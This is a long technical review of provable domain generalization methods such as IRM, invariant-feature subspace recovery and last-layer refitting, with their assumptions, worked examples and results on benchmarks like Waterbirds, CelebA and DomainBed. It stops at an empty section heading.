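# How provable domain generalization methods perform on pretrained features and standard benchmarks

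## Environments, spurious features and what the guarantees promise

Domain generalization means learning from several data sources to predict well on a source unseen in training. For example, a diagnostic model trained on scans from a few hospitals has to work at another one. Each labelled source with its own distribution is called an environment, or domain. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools the examples from all environments and picks the model with the lowest average loss. Since 2019, researchers have proposed several alternatives. Some come with a theorem guaranteeing that, given enough environments, the method finds a predictor that uses no feature whose relation to the label changes between environments.

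The theorems concern linear data with Gaussian noise, while the public benchmarks consist of photographs and sentences. To apply the methods to these benchmarks, researchers run them on frozen features, meaning the outputs of a trained network's last hidden layer, without retraining the network.

### Two rules that fit the same photographs

Suppose that in a set of bird photographs, every waterbird appears in front of water and every landbird in front of forest. A classifier can learn to recognize either the bird or the backdrop. Both rules label every training photograph correctly, and more photographs from the same places will not distinguish them. A picture of a gull in a bamboo forest will, because the two rules label it differently. The bird's shape is an invariant feature because its relation to the label is the same in every environment, while the backdrop is a spurious feature because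 its relation to the label changes. The same ambiguity arises for the goal an agent learns, when pursuing either of two goals earns the same reward throughout training but not in a new setting.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, turned this example into a dataset called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of one photo collection and pasted them onto oceans, lakes and forests from another. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so a rule that uses only the background is right 95% of the time. The team then trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with ERM until it classified every training image correctly. On new images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The average is high partly because the team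 weighted the four combinations by their share of the training set, where birds on mismatched backgrounds are rare.

### A model with both kinds of feature

To prove anything about such failures one needs a precise account of where the data come from. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, supplied the one that most later work in this line has adopted or modified. In environment e, an example arises in four steps:

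- The label y is +1 with probability η and −1 otherwise.
- The d_c invariant features follow z_c ~ N(y μ_c, σ_c² I).
- The d_s spurious features follow z_e ~ N(y μ_e, σ_e² I).
- The observation is x = Rz, where z stacks z_c on top of z_e and R is a fixed matrix that mixes them.

The learner sees x, y and the index of the environment, but never z. η, μ_c, σ_c and R are the same in every environment. Only μ_e and σ_e, the mean and spread of the spurious features, depend on the environment. In the bird example, a component of μ_e is large where the background matches the bird, and changes sign on a coast where landbirds live on the beach and waterbirds nest in the trees.

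Because everything is Gaussian, the best possible classifier within one environment has a simple form. The log-odds of the label are

log [P(y = +1 | z) / P(y = −1 | z)] = (2/σ_c²) μ_c·z_c + (2/σ_e²) μ_e·z_e + log [η/(1 − η)].

The middle term helps in environment e, but its coefficients are wrong in any other environment. Where the sign of μ_e is reversed, the term pushes the prediction toward the wrong class. Removing it leaves what Rosenfeld and colleagues call the optimal invariant predictor, which uses all the invariant features and nothing else. This predictor has the lowest worst-case risk when an adversary can choose μ_e and σ_e freely.

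That safety lowers accuracy in the training environments, sometimes by a lot. In a small simulation, Rosenfeld and colleagues chose parameters under which the invariant features alone gave 71.9% accuracy, while the spurious ones allowed 99.8% on data like the training data. A method that finds the invariant predictor has to give up those roughly 28 points, and the ordinary training objective does not reward doing so.

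The guarantees rest on three conditions, though not every method needs all of them. The first is that the environment means μ_e are affinely independent, which means that no mean is a weighted combination of the others with weights that sum to one. In effect, each added environment has to shift the spurious features in a direction that the earlier ones did not cover. The second is that the variance σ_e² differs between environments. The third is that R is injective, so that two different sets of features never produce the same observation. Some linear map then undoes the mixing, which makes it harmless.

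The conditions on means and variances are mild given unlimited data, because exact violations have probability zero if the environment parameters come from any continuous distribution. But two variances can satisfy the condition and still differ by too little to be useful with a finite sample.

### How spurious features slip past invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, was the method that Rosenfeld and colleagues set out to analyse. It learns a feature map Φ and a classifier β on top of it by solving

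minimize the average over environments of R^e(Φ, β), subject to β minimizing R^e(Φ, ·) in every environment e,

where R^e is the expected loss in environment e. The idea is that a spurious feature calls for different coefficients in different environments, so a map that lets it through will violate the constraint. The constrained problem is hard to solve. In practice people use a version that adds a penalty, λ times the squared gradient of each environment's loss with respect to β, and the two versions agree as λ goes to infinity.

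With too few training environments, the IRM constraint can fail to exclude spurious features. Suppose there are two spurious features, with means (2, 1) in one training environment and (1, 2) in the other, and equal variances. Their sum has mean 3y and the same spread in both environments, so its best coefficient is also the same in both, which satisfies the constraint. The sum also carries information about the label, so including it lowers the training loss, and the solution of the IRM problem includes it. In a new environment with means (−2, −1), the sum has mean −3y and so points to the wrong label. A third training environment with means (2, −1) would exclude the sum, which would have mean y there. Since the three means do not lie on a line, no other combination of the two features would satisfy the constraint either.

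Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that this pattern is general. With at most d_s environments whose means are linearly independent, some feature map that relies on spurious features satisfies the IRM constraint and has strictly lower loss than the optimal invariant predictor. Every non-trivial linear solution that satisfies the constraint is free of spurious features once there are more than d_s environments with non-degenerate means and variances. Rosenfeld and colleagues also showed that with at most d_s environments, a map built only from spurious features can satisfy the constraint and have lower training loss than the invariant predictor, if those features are informative enough.

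The results of their simulation, which had three invariant and six spurious features, closely matched the theorem. With six or fewer environments, IRM behaved like ERM and failed badly when the team reversed the spurious correlations, although in a few runs it found the invariant solution with six. With seven or more, its accuracy under reversal came close to that of the invariant predictor. Even in this toy setting, the optimization was unstable and often collapsed to the ERM solution unless the team tuned λ and the learning rate carefully.

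### What each method needs

A method's environment complexity is the number of training environments it needs before its guarantee holds. This measure assumes unlimited data in each environment, which separates the number of environments from their size. Every count in the table below depends on that assumption, so a practitioner can't use them to decide how many photographs to collect.

| Method | Environments needed | Main assumptions beyond linearity |
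|---|---|---|
| IRM | d_s + 1 | Affinely independent means, non-degenerate variances, injective R, and an exact solution of a non-convex problem |
| ISR-Mean | d_s + 1 | Affinely independent means, injective R |
| ISR-Cov | 2 | Two environments with different spurious variance, injective R |
| ISR-Multiclass | ⌈d_s/k⌉ + 1 for k classes | Means that vary by class as well as by environment and together span the spurious dimensions, injective R |
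| IFM | Order of log d_s | Random noise in each environment's spurious covariance; the guarantee holds with high probability |
| DARE | Rank of the variation in environment means | A different model, with an invariant subspace and limits on how far the test environment may depart from the training ones |

With a hundred spurious dimensions and ten classes, the counts in the first four rows come to 101, 101, 2 and 11.

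*Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) introduces invariant-feature subspace recovery (ISR), which finds the directions in which the data of one class shift between environments and removes them before fitting a classifier. ISR-Mean, the version that compares means, needs as many environments as IRM but drops the condition on the variances. It also replaces IRM's awkward optimization with standard linear algebra, which always reaches the optimum.

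ISR-Cov compares covariances across environments and needs only two, the minimum for any method, since a single environment gives no way to tell spurious features from invariant ones. Two are enough because the model assumes that all spurious features in an environment have the same variance, σ_e², so if σ_e² differs between the two environments, ISR-Cov can detect all of them. It would miss a spurious feature whose mean changed while its variance stayed the same, although the model rules such features out.

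The multi-class version appeared in an extended treatment, *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023). In the two-class model, the class means are mirror images, so the second class adds no new information. When each class has its own means, each of the k classes contributes E − 1 shifts from E environments, so recovery needs k(E − 1) to be at least d_s, which gives the count in the table. Strictly, these within-class shifts must span the spurious dimensions, which is a slightly stronger condition than the paper's formal assumption about the means themselves.

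*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) introduces IFM, an algorithm that repeatedly keeps only the directions whose distributions agree across a fresh batch of environments. Each round shrinks the dimension by a constant factor, so the number of environments needed grows logarithmically with the dimension. The theorem replaces the single variance σ_e² with a full covariance matrix, which may be arbitrary, even adversarial, except that it contains an added random part. This randomness does not prevent the older methods from failing. Under the same assumption, Chen and colleagues proved that IRM can fail with d_s environments or fewer. They also described cases in which any linear classifier with decent accuracy on all the training environments, as ERM's would normally have, is wrong at least half the time once the spurious means flip.

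Low environment counts deserve some suspicion. In the setting Chen and colleagues study, a simpler algorithm would need only a constant number of environments, but they call it "extremely brittle" because it relies on the details of the data model. They regard IFM as more useful, even though it needs a logarithmic number.

*Domain-Adjusted Regression* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2022) treats each environment as its own linear transformation of a shared representation. Its method, DARE, whitens each environment's features separately and then fits one linear classifier, so it can still use features that vary across environments as long as it can realign them. DARE has a different kind of guarantee, a minimax one, meaning that no predictor has a lower worst-case risk over a restricted set of test environments. These environments may vary arbitrarily in directions where the training means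 already varied, but only by a limited amount in other directions.

DARE recovers the minimax predictor once the number of environments reaches the rank of the variation in their means. This rank is at most d_s, so DARE needs at most d_s environments, one fewer than IRM. For the regression form of DARE, Rosenfeld and colleagues also bound the error below this threshold. If most of the variation lies in a few directions, the excess risk shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of environments. The other theorems in the table give no guarantee below their thresholds, and real benchmarks have few environments.

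### Why linear theory meets frozen features

The pixels of a photograph are not a linear function of features such as "waterbird" and "forest", so the assumption x = Rz does not hold for raw images. Theory gives a further reason not to apply IRM directly to pixels. For non-linear maps from features to observations, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that shows how IRM can fail. It uses only invariant features close to the training environments and all features everywhere else. It matches the optimal invariant predictor on all but an exponentially small share of the training data, and its IRM penalty is almost the same. In a test environment whose mean is far enough from the training means, it behaves like ERM on nearly every example.

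Wang and colleagues use a network to handle the non-linearity. They train it by some ordinary method, extract the features from its hidden layers, fit ISR to these features, and replace the network's last linear layer with the result. Here x stands for the frozen features, so the theorem requires only that x be an injective linear function of the underlying invariant and spurious features. The 2022 paper on DARE argues from experiments that this assumption is not unreasonable, on the view that training has already undone most of the complexity of the image. This is a conjecture about what networks learn, and no theorem in the table covers it.

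Separating the classifier from the features also has practical advantages. Fitting a linear classifier takes little compute and is often a convex problem with a single optimal value. When all the methods start from the same features, any difference between their scores comes from the classifier and not from chance variation in training the network. Rosenfeld and colleagues recommend the separation for this reason.

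### The benchmarks and their scores

This literature often uses two families of benchmark, which pose different problems. One tests subpopulation shift, where the test data contain the same groups as the training data but in different proportions. A group is a combination of a label and a spurious attribute, such as waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues set up the three standard datasets for this shift.

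| Dataset | Label | Spurious attribute | Training examples | Groups | Smallest group | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 4,795 | 4 | 56 (waterbirds on land) | 2 |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Male or female | 162,770 | 4 | 1,387 (blond men) | 2 |
| MultiNLI | Entailment, neutral or contradiction | Negation word present or absent | 206,175 | 6 | 1,521 (entailment with negation) | 2 |

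CelebA consists of celebrity portraits. MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The crowdworkers who wrote the sentences often produced contradictions by adding words such as "never" or "nothing", so negation became a shortcut to the answer. (The ISR papers give MultiNLI 20K training examples, apparently a slip, since the smallest group is the same size in both accounts.)

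The last column follows Wang and colleagues, who treat each value of the spurious attribute as one environment. Two environments meet the required number for ISR-Cov, but they meet it for ISR-Mean only if there is a single spurious dimension.

The usual score is worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Sagawa and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 94.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% for standard ERM on CelebA. On MultiNLI, the figures were 82.5% and 65.7%.

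Their own remedy, GroupDRO, changes the training objective to match the score. It minimizes max_g E_g[loss], the expected loss of the currently worst group g, instead of the average loss that ERM minimizes. It needs a group label for every training example. It also needs strong regularization, because once a network fits all its training data perfectly, every group's training loss is already near zero. On CelebA, GroupDRO did no better than ERM until the team used a much larger weight penalty or stopped training early.

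The Waterbirds validation and test sets divide each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds, which affects every score on the benchmark. Anyone who tunes a method on the validation set therefore uses far more balanced data than the training set. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the sets deliberately, to get stable comparisons, and warned that a skewed validation set would make choosing hyperparameters harder and noisier.

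The other family tests domain generalization proper. Researchers leave one environment out of training and measure accuracy on it. They repeat this for each environment and usually report the mean. The five datasets below are part of DomainBed, a public test suite by Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz.

| Dataset | Environments | Available for training |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | Photographs, art paintings, cartoons, sketches | 3 |
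| VLCS | Four older photo collections: Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09, VOC2007 | 3 |
| OfficeHome | Art, clip art, product pictures, everyday photographs | 3 |
| TerraIncognita | Wildlife cameras at four locations | 3 |
| DomainNet | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs, sketches | 5 |

PACS and VLCS hold around ten thousand images each, and DomainNet holds nearly six hundred thousand. None of the three has labels for a spurious attribute, so there are no groups and no worst-group score, and it is not known which features are spurious.

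Accuracy varies widely across held-out environments, which the mean does not show. In 2022, Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted an ordinary linear classifier to frozen ERM features. On VLCS, its accuracy was 97.6% on the Caltech part and 66.1% on the LabelMe part. On DomainNet, it was 59.0% on photographs and 12.6% on quick drawings.

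## What the last layer can do with features learned by ordinary training

A linear classifier on frozen features can only reweight what the network already computes. If no weighted sum of those features separates waterbirds from landbirds on every background, then ISR, DARE and other such methods will fail no matter how many training environments they use. They all assume that ordinary training leaves the invariant information in the last hidden layer, in a form that a linear classifier can use.

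The assumption is only that a good linear classifier exists. Finding it without data from the test domain is a separate and harder problem. To test whether one exists, researchers fit the last layer with data that domain generalization rules out, such as labelled images from the test domain or a set with equal numbers of examples from every group. If the refitted layer does well, a good classifier exists, but the test does not show how to find it from the training domains alone.

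### Fitting the last layer with test-domain data

In their 2022 paper on DARE, Rosenfeld and colleagues asked whether networks fail in new domains because they learn the wrong features or because they put a poor classifier on top of good ones. For each held-out domain in several DomainBed datasets, they compared three procedures:

- Fine-tune a pretrained ResNet-50 with ERM on the training domains, and use it as it is.
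- Freeze the features of that network and fit a new linear classifier to them, using labelled images from the training domains and the test domain together.
- Train the whole network on all the domains, including the test domain, so that no shift between training and test remains.

The paper calls the last two "cheating", although neither trains on the images used for scoring.

Refitting only the linear layer, with access to the test domain, raised accuracy by roughly 10 to 15 points over the best methods of the time, which in practice meant ERM with heavy regularization. It usually came close to training the whole network on all domains and sometimes beat it, though it fell about 5 points short on a few domains. Adapting the features to the test domain as well as the linear layer therefore rarely added much.

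The number of features alone can't explain the refit's accuracy. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features in its last hidden layer, which might let a linear classifier fit almost anything, so Rosenfeld and colleagues repeated the refit, again with test-domain access, on a network that had been pretrained but not fine-tuned. These features did not reliably give good accuracy, so fine-tuning on the training domains must have contributed something. The same pattern held with narrower feature layers, but the advantage over ordinary ERM shrank when they cut the number of features substantially, which suggests that width also contributes.

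The team put 80% of each domain's images in the training split, so the classifier could learn from most of the test domain. The paper's claim that a small amount of target data would be enough is therefore an extrapolation. The result also doesn't show that the refitted classifier ignores spurious features, because a classifier trained on labelled sketches can use any feature that predicts the label in sketches, spurious or not. High accuracy therefore shows that the features suffice for this test domain, which is a weaker property than the invariance in the theorems.

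### Refitting on balanced groups

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) reached a similar conclusion for subpopulation shift. They first used a version of Waterbirds with removable backgrounds. A ResNet-50 trained with the usual 95% correlation between bird and background had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on the same birds against plain grey. When every training bird appeared on its matching background, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. A network trained only on birds against grey did only slightly better on the grey images, at 95.5%. The networks trained with backgrounds had therefore learned to recognize the birds, but the background overrode that information in the final prediction.

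Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), leaves the features alone and replaces the classifier:

1. Train the network with ERM on the full, imbalanced training set. This step needs no group labels.
2. Discard the last layer, and compute the frozen features of a separate set of images with group labels, normally the validation set. Rescale each feature to zero mean and unit variance.
3. Keep every example from the smallest group and draw equally many at random from each of the others.
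4. Fit a logistic regression to this balanced subset, with an ℓ1 penalty, which pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
5. Repeat the draw and the fit ten times, and average the ten sets of weights.

Only the strength of the penalty needs tuning. The team fitted with different strengths on one half of the validation set, chose the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refitted on the whole set.

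On Waterbirds, the refit used about 500 examples for 2,048 features, so the penalty matters. Without it, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7%. On CelebA, the smallest group, blond men, makes up about 1% of the images, so each balanced subset contains only about 4% of the validation set. Building these subsets still requires group labels for the whole validation set. GroupDRO, which also uses group labels for every training image, scored 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA in the same comparison.

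The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for DFR and its variants, all with a ResNet-50.

| How the network learned its features | Last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, then fine-tuning | Original | 74.9 | 46.9 |
| Pretraining, then fine-tuning | Refit on balanced training images | 90.2 | 80.7 |
| Pretraining, then fine-tuning | Refit on balanced validation images | 92.9 | 88.3 |
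| Pretraining, then fine-tuning without minority groups | Original | 31.9 | 21.7 |
| Pretraining, then fine-tuning without minority groups | Refit on balanced training images | 89.9 | 89.0 |
| Training from scratch | Original | 6.9 | 39.8 |
| Training from scratch | Refit on balanced validation images | 53.9 | 85.0 |
| Pretraining only | Refit on balanced validation images | 88.7 | 73.1 |

Along with the gains, refitting the last layer on validation images lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA.

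The fourth and fifth rows are perhaps the most surprising. The network learned its features without any images of birds on the wrong background or blond men, yet a new last layer brought it to about 90%. On CelebA it reached 89.0%, compared with 80.7% for the network that had trained on the blond men and was then refit on the same images. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the refit needs images the network has not already trained on.

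DFR also made worst-group accuracy less sensitive to the settings used in the original training. Across eight combinations of learning rate, weight decay, batch size and augmentation on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before the refit and from 88.0% to 93.1% after it. Sensitivity to these settings may be one reason papers report such different ERM baselines for the same dataset and architecture, including the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues measured.

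Fine-tuning the whole pretrained network on only the small balanced set, without the imbalanced training data, reached 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, below DFR on both. So the larger, biased dataset is still worth using to learn features, even though training on it yields a bad classifier.

### What changes the quality of the features

If refitting the last layer removes most of the damage, the score after refitting can also serve as a measure of the features. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used DFR scores this way to compare networks trained by many different methods. Differences between networks that disappear after the refit came from the last layer.

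By this measure, GroupDRO learned hardly better features than ERM. On Waterbirds, the refit raised ERM's score from 68.8% to 91.1%, while GroupDRO's went from 90.6% to 90.0%. The team ran similar comparisons on six datasets, adding two methods that reweight the loss by group or by class. After the refit, no method beat ERM by more than one or two points. The best GroupDRO runs also gained nothing from DFR, except on a satellite-image dataset where the refit could adapt to newer photographs. This suggests that their last layer was already close to optimal and that GroupDRO's benefit comes mostly from that layer.

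The choice of network and pretraining data mattered much more. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models each on Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 each on the satellite images and a set of chest X-rays. Except on the X-rays, worst-group accuracy after the refit rose roughly linearly with ordinary accuracy on data like the training data. Convolutional networks and vision transformers followed the same trend. The best model, a ConvNext Large (a newer convolutional network) pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA with only ERM and DFR.

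ResNet-50 networks that started from random weights did badly on Waterbirds and the satellite images, and somewhat less badly on CelebA. Kirichenko and colleagues saw the same contrast and attributed it to Waterbirds having too few training images for a network to learn good features from scratch. The usual supervised pretraining worked best, but self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels, came close.

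Some standard advice, such as using weight decay and early stopping, affects the classifier more than the features. On CelebA, training without weight decay gave the worst scores before the last layer was refit and the best scores afterward. Early stopping, which GroupDRO and the reweighting methods need on many datasets, made little difference to the features. Late in training, the classifier seems to rely more on the spurious feature, while the network retains the information about the invariant one.

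Pretrained features gave strong results on Waterbirds without any fine-tuning. The apparent conflict with the control that Rosenfeld and colleagues ran comes mostly from the difference in datasets. Photographs of birds are similar to the images ImageNet networks learn from, and the larger ImageNet includes many of the Waterbirds species among its classes. On CelebA, where the task is to classify hair colour, the same ResNet-50 gained 15 points from fine-tuning. Waterbirds is therefore a poor test of whether ERM learns good features from biased data, since much of the learning took place during pretraining.

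### Where a new last layer is not enough

In the successful cases above, the features already contained what the classifier needed. *Features are fate* (2024) analyses what happens when they do not, using a linear network pretrained on one target function, with coefficient vector β_s, and then refitted on another, with coefficient vector β_t. If θ is the angle between the two vectors, refitting the last layer leaves an error of about sin²θ, which is a quarter of the signal at 30 degrees. More data cannot remove this error, because it comes from the part of the new target that lies outside the span of the old features. Training from scratch on the new target has no such minimum error, although it may need more data to do well.

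Kirichenko and colleagues deliberately produced a version of this failure. They placed a small image of a handwritten 0 or 1 above a harder picture and let the lower picture determine the label. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a refit recovered the class of the lower picture almost perfectly. At 100%, the original network had a worst-group accuracy of zero, and the result of the refit depended on how hard the lower picture was. When that picture was a handwritten 7 or 9, the refit reached 99%. When it was a car or a truck, the refit did no better than one on features from a network trained only on the digits, which reached 61.4%. The digit alone was enough to fit the training data, and the network had apparently learned nothing useful about vehicles.

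This case matters for domain generalization because a shortcut may hold without exception in every training domain. But the network in this experiment was small and started from random weights. The pretrained ResNet-50's features still captured the birds on Waterbirds when the background was perfectly correlated with bird type.

Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify an image by its texture when texture and shape conflict. The standard ResNet-50 classified by shape in 21.4% of such cases. Refitting its last layer on a version of ImageNet with the original textures removed raised this to 34.0%, and training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. The frozen features therefore contained usable shape information, but refitting the last layer increased the use of shape much less than learning new features did.

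Features can also fail because the new images are unlike anything in pretraining. *Are Current Continual Learning Methods Truly Agnostic?* (2025) describes artificial images split into two classes by an arbitrary hyperplane. Logistic regression could separate the classes using raw pixels, but neither a one-layer nor a two-layer classifier could separate them using features from an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18, because the network had discarded the relevant differences. The example is extreme, since the images have no natural content, but it shows that pretrained features can lose information that a new task needs.

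Under a realistic shift, whether retraining the last layer is enough can depend on the model. *ShadowTransfer* (2026) tests the detection of shadows in overhead images of a city held out from training. Retraining only the decoder, which turns features into a shadow map, restored the performance of two of the three models tested. For the third, the failure lay in the encoder, which computes the features. A decoder is more flexible than a linear layer, so this test is more lenient than retraining a linear layer alone.

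The satellite images in the study by Izmailov and colleagues, which fall into 62 classes, are another hard case. After DFR, their best model classified 50.6% of images correctly in the region where it was least accurate, compared with the best published result of 47.6%. On the chest X-rays, DFR often brought no improvement.

Izmailov and colleagues leave open whether another training method would give better features than ERM. GroupDRO and the two reweighting methods mainly change how much each example counts in training. The study did not test methods designed to make a network learn more varied features, but named several as candidates for future work. The near-tie between ERM and GroupDRO is therefore not evidence that ERM's features are the best available.

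### Why refitting works, and finding the classifier without test data

In 2023, Tyler LaBonte and colleagues reported that refitting the last layer could raise worst-group accuracy even when the held-out data were as imbalanced as the training data. They called this a "free lunch". If the effect were real, it would be useful for domain generalization, because refitting would improve the classifier without any information about groups or test domains.

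Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) give an explanation in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that makes the effect much less surprising. They first suspected neural collapse, a state late in training in which the features of all training examples in a class converge to a single point. That point would lie close to the majority group and bias the classifier. The features of fresh data would not have collapsed, so refitting the last layer on them might find the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, which can favour minority groups.

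Both parts of this explanation failed when tested. The features had not collapsed on any of four benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual training length. The refitted classifier was still far from the widest-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps, and a group's margin predicted its accuracy poorly.

The team then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training data and the refit data, while holding the amount of data fixed. For a fair comparison, they also trained the ERM baseline on the refit data. Refitting gave significant gains only when the refit data had better group balance than the training data, and it did harm when the balance was worse. On Waterbirds and on CivilComments, a dataset of toxic online comments, the accuracy of a refit at a given ratio had a correlation above 0.9 with that of ERM trained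 at the same ratio.

The earlier gains came mostly from hidden improvements in how the data were balanced. On Waterbirds, the refit had used part of the better-balanced validation set. On CelebA and CivilComments, the ERM baseline had used a form of class balancing that damages the network. Automatic feature reweighting, another method whose refit needs no group labels, gives more weight to examples that the ERM model gets wrong. Those examples come disproportionately from minority groups, so the weighting balances the groups indirectly.

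DFR learns which features to rely on from a balanced set, in which the background no longer predicts the label, so a classifier gains little by using it. Whoever balances the set has to know which attribute is spurious or have a good proxy for it. In domain generalization, nobody supplies that knowledge for the test domain. Kirichenko and colleagues note that the training data in their benchmarks usually contain examples of every test group, and that applying DFR to unseen domains is not straightforward.

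Rosenfeld and colleagues also fitted linear classifiers to frozen ERM features using only the training domains. They compared plain ERM with IRM, GroupDRO, DARE and a version of ERM that weights the domains equally. On 16 of the 18 held-out domains in four datasets, the best of the four alternatives beat plain ERM by 0.4 to 4.1 points. Plain ERM scored highest on the other two, both in VLCS. Access to the test domain had raised accuracy by 10 to 15 points. The comparison is rough because the two experiments use different baselines, but every method that saw only the training domains missed most of the gain that the frozen features allow.

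## Removing the spurious subspace from frozen features

Unlike deep feature reweighting, invariant-feature subspace recovery (ISR) refits the last layer on the original, imbalanced training data. Before refitting, it uses the environment labels to decide which directions in feature space to suppress.

### Comparing class means

Split the mixing matrix R into two blocks, so that x = Az_c + Bz_e. Among examples with label +1, the mean observation in environment e is then

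x̄_e = Aμ_c + Bμ_e.

The first term is the same in every environment, so any difference between two of these means comes from the spurious features. ISR-Mean, the simpler of the two algorithms that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses this fact in four steps:

1. In each environment, average the features of all examples with label +1.
2. Subtract the overall average from these E means, which cancels Aμ_c. Then apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies and gives each an eigenvalue that measures how much.
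3. Keep the directions with eigenvalue zero, along which the class means do not vary at all.
4. Project the training examples of both classes onto the kept directions and fit a linear classifier by ERM.

A kept direction p is orthogonal to every shift B(μ_e − μ̄), where μ̄ is the average spurious mean. With more than d_s environments and affinely independent means, these shifts span the column space of B, so p·B = 0 and p·x = p·Az_c, which contains no spurious feature. There are d_c such directions, and because R is injective, they retain everything in z_c. The classifier from step 4 is therefore the optimal invariant predictor.

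With E ≤ d_s environments, PCA finds at most E − 1 directions of variation, so the rest of the spurious subspace looks invariant. The 2022 pseudocode keeps the d_c directions with the smallest eigenvalues, but here more than d_c directions tie at zero, and an unlucky choice among them could discard the invariant features. In their 2023 extension, Wang and colleagues recommend removing only the directions that vary. Under the model, this keeps all the invariant features but leaves some spurious directions in place.

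### An example with three features

Suppose there is one invariant feature with μ_c = 1 and two spurious ones. All variances are 1, the classes are equally common, and R is the identity matrix, so the learner observes the features unmixed. The spurious means are (1, 0) in the first environment and (0, 1) in the second.

The class means over all three features are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). After centring they become (0, ½, −½) and (0, −½, ½), so PCA finds one direction of variation, (0, 1, −1), with eigenvalue ½. ISR-Mean removes the difference between the two spurious features and keeps the invariant feature z_c and the sum of the spurious features, s.

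The sum s has mean y and variance 2 in both environments, so it can't be identified as spurious from the class means. It also predicts the label, so the classifier uses it. The best classifier on the kept features has log-odds 2z_c + s and is right 89.0% of the time in the training environments, compared with 84.1% for z_c alone. In a test environment with spurious mean (−1, −1), s has mean −2y, which cancels the average contribution of the invariant feature, and accuracy falls to 50%. Using z_c alone would still give 84.1%.

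IRM can fail in the same way when it has too few environments. If the two environments are equally large, ISR-Mean doesn't improve on ERM here. By symmetry, ERM on the original features already gives both spurious features the same weight, so it learns the same classifier.

Adding a third environment with spurious mean (1, 1) solves the problem. PCA then finds two directions of variation, (0, 1, −1) with eigenvalue 1/3 and (0, 1, 1) with eigenvalue 1/9, and removing them leaves only z_c. A third environment at (½, ½) would not help, because it lies on the line between the first two, so the sum of the two spurious features still has mean y.

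### Comparing covariances

ISR-Cov, the second algorithm, looks at how the examples of one class spread around their mean. Under the model, the covariance of the +1 class in environment e is

Σ_e = σ_c² AAᵀ + σ_e² BBᵀ.

Subtracting one environment's covariance from another's cancels the invariant part and leaves (σ_1² − σ_2²) BBᵀ. ISR-Cov keeps the eigenvectors of this difference whose eigenvalues are near zero. It ranks the eigenvalues by absolute value because they can be negative. The final fit is the same as in ISR-Mean.

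If the variance of both spurious features in the example rises from 1 to 4 in the second environment, the difference of the covariances is a diagonal matrix with entries 0, −3 and −3. The nonzero entries correspond to the two spurious directions, so two environments are enough to identify both, whatever the spurious means are.

With finite data, no eigenvalue is exactly zero, and when the variances are close, sampling noise can hide the spurious directions. To make the method more robust, Wang and colleagues repeat the procedure for several pairs of environments in their experiments and combine the resulting subspaces. This doesn't help on Waterbirds, CelebA or MultiNLI, which have only two environments and therefore only one pair.

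Covariances also take more data to estimate than means. The covariance matrix of a ResNet-50's 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, while the smallest Waterbirds group has 56 images.

### A check on data that fit the model

Wang and colleagues first tested both algorithms on Linear Unit-Tests, a set of small artificial problems that Benjamin Aubin and colleagues, including the lead author of IRM, published in 2021. Each problem had five invariant and five spurious features. Wang's team varied the number of training environments from 2 to 10, with 10,000 examples in each, and averaged the results over 50 random seeds. In the test environments, they shuffled the spurious features across examples, which breaks the features' relation to the label. Reversing that relation would be a harder test. They compared the algorithms with ERM, IRM, a variant of IRM, and an oracle (the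 optimal invariant predictor).

One of the problems closely follows the Gaussian model. On this problem, ISR-Mean matched the oracle once it had more than five environments, as the theorem predicts, while IRM and the other methods needed more. The original version gives every feature the same variance in every environment, so it cannot test ISR-Cov. Wang and colleagues made a variant in which the variance of the spurious features changes between environments, and ISR-Cov matched the oracle on it with two or more environments.

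In another problem, cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, and the share of exceptions differs between environments. Both algorithms matched the oracle with a few environments, fewer than the theorem for ISR-Mean requires. This is possible because the data is built so that all five spurious features shift together along a single line, which leaves ISR-Mean only one direction to find. For example, when the share of typical backgrounds goes from 95% to 97%, the class mean of every spurious feature moves from 0.90 to 0.94.

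The results held when the team mixed the features with a random rotation. They confirm that the algebra works with 10,000 examples per environment and ten features, on data built to satisfy most of the assumptions. They do not show whether the features of a real network satisfy those assumptions.

### Scores on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

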